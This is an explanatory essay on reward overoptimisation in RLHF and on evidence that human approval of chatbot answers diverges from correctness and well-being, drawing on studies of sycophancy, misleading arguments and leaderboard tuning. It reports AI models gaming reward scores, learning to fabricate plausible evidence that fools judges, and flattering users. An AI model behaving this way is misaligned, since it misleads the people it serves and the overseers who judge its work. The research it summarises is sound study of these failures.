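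Larger models were less prone to decline, which looks inconsistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters. The likely explanation is that DPO uses one model as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Within each model size, the researchers found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit score picked out preferred answers and how good the model's own summaries were. As with held-out choices, the version that best predicts raters' choices may not be the best one to use. The evidence comes from one summarisation task scored by an AI judge, though the researchers saw similar hump-shaped curves with another model and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

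### When quality rises, falls or does neither

Quality does not have to rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for best-of-n and similar methods as optimisation increases:

- quality improves throughout;
- quality improves and then declines, which is the familiar overoptimisation curve;
- quality declines and then improves;
- quality declines from the start.

Their proof relies on the fact that a larger n steadily shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. They state the result for any bounded measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose an answer has quality 1 if its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and quality 0 otherwise. Then the mean quality of the best of n answers is 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 50 and almost 1 for n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n,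 the list of four is complete if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

Selecting answers by preference score improves quality at first if better answers tend to have higher scores across the starting model's whole output. Under the strongest selection, quality is still improving if the very highest-scoring answers are better than those just below them. Overoptimisation occurs when the score is informative across ordinary answers but misleading at the top. If raters mostly reward something harmful when they compare answers, quality can decline from the start.

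Errors in a proxy reward can matter even if they affect only a small share of answers at the top of its range. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward exactly, except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. If that region covers the top 5% of answers, the highest-scoring of 14 answers falls inside it about half the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 falls inside it 92% of the time.

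Part of the case for optimising preference scores is that some errors in them are harmless. Best-of-n selection only needs the score to rank responses correctly, so a score that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Gans proves that when score and quality are equal, the KL-penalised policy is at least as good as the starting model for every λ.

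Optimising even a flawed score can be very useful if done in moderation. In the three-answer example, λ = 0.05 raises quality from 0.74 to 0.86, almost three-quarters of the way to the maximum of 0.9. The gold scores in the founding experiment also rose before they fell, and Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no overoptimisation in their largest model when they trained it with IPO. So overoptimisation doesn't show that RLHF is useless, and a company that stops optimising near the peak may improve its model's answers a good deal.

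Some researchers expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that any score compresses a complicated human objective and so gives different behaviours the same number. For example, a flawed score might not distinguish a valid proof from an invented one. Under strong optimisation, a policy then learns whichever behaviour is easier to produce. They call the resulting failures an inevitable consequence of optimising under such limits.

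Wahi objects that reducing quality to a single number doesn't prove that important information is lost, because one number can preserve all the distinctions a task requires. He also argues that a score doesn't necessarily become less accurate as a policy moves further from the starting model. The policy can move a long way in a direction where the score is right, or reach a flaw in the score after moving only a short way. Both objections seem correct, and for a narrow task, such as checking a sum, a score can keep everything that matters. But advice about someone's health or marriage involves far more considerations, and it would be surprising if a score fitted to pairwise choices ranked every possible answer correctly.

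A score can also rise while quality stays the same. Wahi reports that an automated search rewrote the instructions for an AI system that identifies defects and explains its decisions. One rewrite raised an AI judge's approval rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

### How much further more comparisons can go

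If a reward model's mistakes come from too little data, collecting more should help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, ask how much. They prove an upper limit on the average gain over the starting model:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Under the model, qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution, so the best of N answers is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so on average a policy can't do much better than choosing the best of those. Similarly, a divergence of K allows roughly a choice among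 exp(K) answers.

The lower of the two limits determines the result. If K is small, the policy stays too close to the starting model to use all the information in the comparisons. If K is larger than the comparisons can support, further optimisation brings no improvement and may lead the policy to follow the reward model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

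Researchers tested the predicted effect of data with a much larger version of the founding experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had between 600 million and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were clean, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of them.

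The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Under either rule, returns diminish quickly. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by about 40%, and then doubling M would add less than 3%.

The theory assumes that the quality of one answer is unrelated to the quality of any other, so comparing two answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another, so the close fit is somewhat surprising. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates RLHF. Their gold standard was a reward model, as in the 2022 study, and they leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

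### What technical remedies can repair

In the three-answer example, mean quality is 0.86 or 0.55 depending on the weight of the KL penalty. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Setting the penalty well requires knowing roughly where quality peaks, which can't be read from the score because it keeps rising past that point. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best setting for best-of-n and related methods. It requires a sample of answers with both their scores and an independent measure of their quality. They suggest getting that measure from a stronger reward model or an AI judge, so the result depends on how well that substitute measures quality. In some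 of their tests, the proxy scores matched the gold standard so poorly that the best setting was not to optimise at all.

A penalty also protects better against rare bad answers than against common ones. If the starting model wrote the showy answer 20% of the time instead of 2%, and each of the others 40% of the time, optimising with λ = 0.05 would raise mean quality only from 0.680 to about 0.684. The showy answer would already be so common that the policy would not need to move far from the starting model.

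Gans suggests a larger λ as a precaution when developers doubt the score. Where practical, he prefers to keep the model's range of answers broad and apply preferences afterwards, by scoring several candidates and choosing one. Developers could then replace a faulty score without retraining the model. Sampling too many candidates could still overoptimise the score.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only where they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the setting that Gao and colleagues had devised. Suppose three reward models score the showy answer at 0.64, 0.50 and 0.45, and all score the plain one at about 0.62. A developer who uses the lowest score for each answer will choose the plain one. This works when the reward models make different mistakes, but those that share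 training data or a base model are likely to share some. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. When showy answers make up 23% of the output, raters will see many of them, and if they judge them poor, the next reward model will score them lower. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the constants a and b don't change and that distances from successive rounds add up. Covering a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, then adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. That is probably optimistic, and the researchers note that the formula must fail once the rounds become too short. Fresh comparisons also wouldn't reduce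 the random noise in the scores.

Some developers instead replace human raters with an AI judge or a program that checks answers. Wang and colleagues argue that this changes the error without removing it. A policy trained on an AI judge's choices can learn to exploit the judge's stylistic preferences and the kinds of error it misses. A program that checks only the final answer to a maths problem gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up working. Passing that check is still very good evidence that the answer is correct, so the check may be enough for someone who only needs the answer.

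These remedies deal with the mismatch between a score and the judgements it is supposed to predict, but they can't correct the judgements themselves. Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer the reassuring answer about chest pain to the advice to see a doctor. A larger reward model with more data will estimate the 0.85-point gap more precisely. The members of an ensemble will agree, because each will learn roughly the same gap. If the developer asks for fresh comparisons, about 70% of raters will choose the reassuring answer again.

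A KL penalty would limit the harm, but it can't make the policy better than the starting model. If the starting model gives the reassuring answer a quarter of the time, optimisation raises that to 34% even under a heavy penalty, with λ at 2. Quality declines from the start of optimisation, so there is no peak at which to stop. An experiment that used these raters' approval as its gold standard would show steady improvement. To detect the harm, researchers would have to measure something else, such as whether the advice was correct or what happened to the people who followed it.

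## Experiments that compare people's approval with how they fare

A few teams have measured people's approval and a second outcome in the same experiment: correctness, the result of a purchase, willingness to apologise after a quarrel, or psychological health.

### Approved answers and correct answers

Long Ouyang and colleagues, who introduced InstructGPT in 2022, reported that raters strongly preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the RLHF stage, while making the answers more popular, also made this kind of error more common, since a version trained only on example answers made up information even less often.

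In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. They used two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Several readers with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, about 34 on average.

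For question answering, the researchers tried one reward model that imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit, and another that was trained on comparisons from Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people's verdicts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63), but it was still an imitation of human feedback.

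The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program. For each task, the judges assessed answers to 250 questions from the models before and after training. They didn't know which version had produced each answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Training changed their verdicts a lot, although it barely changed how often the models were right.

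| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating earlier judges | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer, or offered evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible, sometimes including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. The judges put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on questions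 in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs.

A control experiment supports the view that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct according to the answer key, correctness rose, and judges approved far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imitation rewards. But approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, so it again failed to reflect the change in correctness. The question-answering model had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so many judges said they were unsure.

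Checking was unusually hard in this study. The judges had three minutes, but the passages were about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. The models are also small and old by current standards. A later review of the code, posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that errors in the training set-up explain much of the effect, and found no support for the original claim after correcting them in one experiment. So the study is better evidence that approval can diverge from correctness when judges can't check the answers than of how often this happens in ordinary training.

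### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

Wen and colleagues' judges could have found the right answer with enough time, but someone asking for advice often can't, because the outcome lies in the future. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people who rate advice immediately are rating what they expect to happen, and that the advice itself can raise those expectations.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. Her utility is 1 if she buys a suitable set at the lowest available price, −1 if she buys an unsuitable one and 0 if she buys nothing. An honest chatbot tells her that none of them is suitable, so she buys nothing and may be a little disappointed. A dishonest one tells her that the cheapest set has 8K. She buys it, expecting a utility of 1, and rates the chatbot highly, but her actual utility is −1.

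Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages:

foresight value = E[ U(s) ], with s drawn from what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = E[ U(s) ], with s drawn from a model of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her

Here, s is the state of the world and U(s) is the utility the user can expect from it. A chatbot trained on foresight values can improve its score by changing the user's beliefs, even if her situation doesn't improve. With hindsight values, a false claim about the television brings no reward, because it doesn't change which features the set has. The researchers therefore propose showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for their feedback. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't gain by misleading the customer about it.

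They also prove that feedback becomes more accurate as raters see further ahead. If a rater sees the first N steps after the conversation, later events can change the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit shrinks because distant events count for less by assumption. If each step is a week, a heart attack a year away has less than half a per cent of the weight of one today. For the man with tightness in his chest, a developer would need a γ much closer to 1, and would have to simulate much further ahead.

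The training experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In the shopping version, a chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. A much larger language model played the customer and gave the feedback, either straight after the conversation or after being shown whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. With feedback straight after the conversation, one chatbot reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' average utility was −0.71, which was worse than if they had bought nothing. When the feedback came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was +0.18.

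The researchers then recruited 200 people to use one of two chatbots, both trained on this kind of simulated feedback. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating on the same scale.

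| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot over the other, since a difference of 0.05 is far too small to be meaningful with about 100 people in each group. Yet one chatbot left people much better off in the task, so better advice didn't have to be less popular in this experiment. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight were correlated with the utility they later got, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

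The setting favours hindsight, however. The researchers assigned the requirement, nobody spent their own money on the products, and the outcome was a plain fact that people could take into account in their second rating. Few decisions about a career or a marriage have outcomes that are so quick and easy to judge. The chatbots' replies were also generated in advance, for only ten shopping scenarios. Simulated customers supplied all the training feedback, although in a separate check they chose the same service as the majority of people in all ten scenarios tested.

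Even in hindsight, people may not know whether another choice would have been better. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. After buying the $950 model, she would have learned that it had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one did. Similarly, patients who follow medical advice find out how they fared but rarely how they would have fared on different advice.

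### Agreement and the willingness to apologise

A purchase mostly affects the buyer, but advice about a quarrel also affects the other person, who has no say in rating it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied such advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Sycophancy usually means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. The researchers looked at a form they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms what a user has done or plans to do.

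They first compared 11 language models with people. The article reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and news coverage such as The Decoder's repeated the phrase. The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues lists the counts behind the comparison for general requests for advice. Of the human replies that took a clear position on the user's action, 39% endorsed it, compared with an average of 87% for the 11 models. The gap is 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

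The figure of 49 seems to be an average over three sets of prompts. In the second set, Reddit users had voted that the person describing a dispute was in the wrong, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so a relative increase can't be calculated. In the third set, people described actions such as deceiving someone or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

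The first comparison leaves out replies that took no clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. If we count every reply, the models explicitly endorsed the user about 25% of the time on average, and people did so about 12% of the time. The gap is then only 13 points, but the models still endorsed users about twice as often. The human replies came mostly from popular Reddit comments, with a few from advice columnists, and may be blunter than what a friend would say. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current.

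Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, people rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves.

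| Effect of the agreeable reply | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also approved of the replies that had these effects, rating the agreeable ones 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the agreeable source 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. A warmer tone did not significantly change the effect on people's judgement of themselves. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. If raters resemble these participants, a developer who trains on the raters' comparisons will reward agreement, as Sharma and colleagues' analysis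 of Anthropic's data also suggests.

These effects come from a single reading or conversation, and people reported their intentions within minutes. Nobody checked whether they apologised later. The closest thing to behaviour was a message participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. This is better evidence than a rating, but the recipient was imaginary, so apologising had no real consequences. The effects could fade by the next morning, or grow if someone consults the same agreeable chatbot after every argument.

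Less willingness to apologise is not always worse, either. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit vote is some independent evidence that an apology was due. The real conflicts had no such verdict, and the researchers had deliberately asked about situations in which either side might have a point. One of their examples was a person whose partner was upset that she had gone to her ex's art show without mentioning it. Perhaps she should apologise, but if her partner is controlling, an answer that made her want to change herself would harm her, and the researchers would still count her reaction as a success.

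The experiments had no condition with a balanced reply. In the live chats, the critical chatbot had to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the person told it. As might be expected, people preferred a chatbot that always took their side to one that never did, but they might have liked a balanced one best. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that readers often took neutral replies as agreement. *Science* also published a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which accepts the causal effect but raises questions about method and interpretation.

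Without that condition, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from flattery and how much from criticism. The results still show that people can give the higher rating to the reply that leaves them less willing to make amends when others think they should. Whether participants ended up worse off is unknown, because the researchers didn't measure their well-being or what happened to their relationships.

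### Attachment and psychological health

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues measured well-being in randomised trials with 3,532 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot repeatedly over about a month. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for instance by sounding like a friend who hoped to talk again. To do this, they added a pattern called a steering vector to the model's internal activity in larger or smaller amounts.

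People found moderately relationship-seeking chatbots the most appealing and became most attached to them, so a company that optimised for appeal would probably settle on a moderate amount of this behaviour. But a month of conversations, even about emotional matters, brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health, while the signs of attachment persisted. Liking a chatbot and wanting to keep using it were therefore poor evidence that it was improving people's lives.

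This result is weaker than a finding of harm. People may reasonably enjoy a conversation that does nothing for their mental health, as they enjoy a crossword. Hedonists and desire theorists could both count that as a benefit. But a company couldn't cite the chatbot's appeal as evidence that it relieves loneliness or anxiety. A month may also be too short for benefits or harms to appear.

In another trial, people both liked a chatbot and got better. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapy dialogues written with expert guidance. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to either four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, whose members also rated their bond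 with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

People can therefore both like a chatbot and benefit from it, at least when its developers designed it to treat a problem and people use it for that purpose. But Therabot's developers had not trained it to maximise users' ratings, so its success is not evidence that such training would have helped. Because the control group had no chatbot, the trial also can't show whether a less likeable version would have worked just as well.

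## What feedback from deployed systems shows

Companies that run chatbots see how millions of people react to answers about their own lives. Their records can reveal rare events and changes over a year or more, which most experiments are too small or too short to detect. But people choose which chatbot to use, what to ask it and whether to rate it. If approval is correlated with some outcome in these records, those choices may explain the correlation better than the answers do.

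### An update that users liked in tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

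The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give to ChatGPT's replies. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how separate tests can miss such a problem. A user shares a poor business plan, and the starting model is equally likely to write a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply scores one point higher, but each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.4 points. With λ at 0.1, a team that tested each change separately would see the optimised model flatter the user only 0.25% of the time. The rate rises to 12% with two changes and 88% with all three.

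Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model, and the company's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the model.

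These people were judging replies to their own messages, so a mismatch between paid raters and users can't explain the failure. OpenAI said in its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who disliked the update may also have been a minority whose reactions had little effect on the average.

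The case is weaker evidence against preference scores in general, because the main reward signal had restrained flattery and may have relied partly on human preferences. OpenAI says its signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, but it doesn't say what the main one measured. It also gave no figures from the user test and made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

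Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%.

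At the same time, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, before retiring it in February 2026. The protests are strong evidence that these users preferred GPT-4o, which by then no longer had the April update. They are much weaker evidence that the model was good for them, since people might miss a model that flatters them as much as one that gives useful advice.

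### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

In a 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that conversations with Claude were undermining people's judgement. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

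A Claude model rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on a scale from none to severe, after another Claude model had filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Severe cases were rare, according to the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | What a severe case looks like | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
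| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These estimates required observation on this scale, because an experiment with 2,400 conversations would probably not include a single severe case of the last kind. The rates also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The estimates are rough, however. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could still often have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

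Signs of actual distortion were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, sometimes ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message the next day may never tell Claude.

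The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values. This is partly because the researchers identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who writes "it wasn't me" is unlikely to click thumbs up. The ratings from people who had apparently adopted false beliefs are more informative, because they stayed above average. A person who doesn't know that a chatbot has misled her has no reason to complain. Asking for her rating later, as Liang and colleagues propose, would help only if she had found out by then.

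These ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and that could explain the whole difference. Suppose 70% of users are pleased with their conversation, whether it is about software or a break-up, and 5% of pleased users click thumbs up. If 10% of displeased software users click thumbs down, 54% of the software ratings will be positive. If only 5% of displeased users click thumbs down after a conversation about a break-up, because they are more reluctant to share it, 70% of the break-up ratings will be positive. The researchers found the same pattern within every subject area, so differences between subjects can't be the full explanation. But people who want validation may still rate differently from others who ask about the same subject.

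The same problem affects the trend over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025. New models may have contributed. Users may also have had fewer simple mistakes to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the feedback. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across generations of its models.

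Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, their term for a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example with a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used best-of-n selection to see which kinds of reply the preference model favoured.

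Selecting more strongly for high reward-model scores barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore didn't favour such replies, whereas users' thumbs ratings did, but it did little to screen them out. Developers who train on a broader standard than users' immediate approval may thus avoid some of the faults of relying on that approval. The test was artificial, though, and the AI grader sometimes classified nearly identical replies differently. Such random errors would make a real tendency in either direction harder to detect.

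The researchers also suggest that people may give high ratings because they have a robust desire to defer. By their definition, deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. A woman who finds dating messages tedious might be glad to have Claude write them, and still be glad a year later. On the preference-satisfaction theory, she would be better off. Researchers can't use the thumbs data to distinguish her from someone who will later feel that the messages weren't hers, because both would click thumbs up today. They would have to interview people or follow them over time to tell the difference.

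### What voters on public leaderboards reward

Visitors' votes on Arena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, agree fairly well with tests of correctness, but they also respond to presentation. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced "style control", which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula behind the rankings:

log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ · [ style(A) − style(B) ]

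Style here means features such as an answer's length and how many headings and lists it has, and γ is the estimated effect of each feature on the vote. After correcting for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

Length had by far the largest effect of these features. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. An answer one unit longer on the site's normalised scale would therefore win about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal one, while an answer with one more unit of headings would win about 51%. When the researchers also controlled for emoji and positive tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

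Voters may prefer longer answers because padding sways them or because the extra text is useful. A beginner who wants every step of a white sauce recipe is right to choose the longer answer, and correcting for length would discount her reason. Arena acknowledges that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation. Researchers could test the effect of padding more cleanly by adding empty sentences to randomly chosen answers and checking whether those answers won more votes.

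The experimental Llama 4 model is the clearest case of a company tuning a model to voters' tastes. In April 2025, it ranked second on LMArena, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users then noticed that Meta's public version did not give the long, emoji-filled answers that had won those votes. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

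The second-place ranking accurately reflected what voters liked, but it misled anyone who read it as a measure of the underlying model's ability, because most of the advantage disappeared in a version with the same name and a different style. The votes don't show whether the popular version was also less accurate, and outsiders don't know everything that Meta changed between the two versions.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers argue that a company can inflate its score by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. If 27 equally good variants each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

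LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the inflation at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that it shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. That is a good reply to the concern that a variant scores well by luck. But if a company picks the variant whose style voters actually prefer, the advantage will persist as new votes arrive. LMArena says any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is true only if being more popular with voters counts as an improvement.

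Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the site's share of the data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from the site's prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that an AI judge decided those wins, so the experiment doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the answers.

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena tightened its rules on customised models. It also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Other leaderboards now make similar corrections for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (September 2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Correcting for loading time is easier to justify than correcting for length, because a delay isn't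 part of the answer.

### Continued use and well-being

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and tended to confide in it more. Among people with similar well-being at the start, those with heavier use at the second survey reported slightly lower well-being, even though coming back to a chatbot for a year seems a more considered endorsement than a vote that takes a few seconds.

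The researchers think this may be because chatbots take time away from other people. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. A one-standard-deviation increase in time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a very small indirect link between use and well-being, about −0.02 standard deviations.

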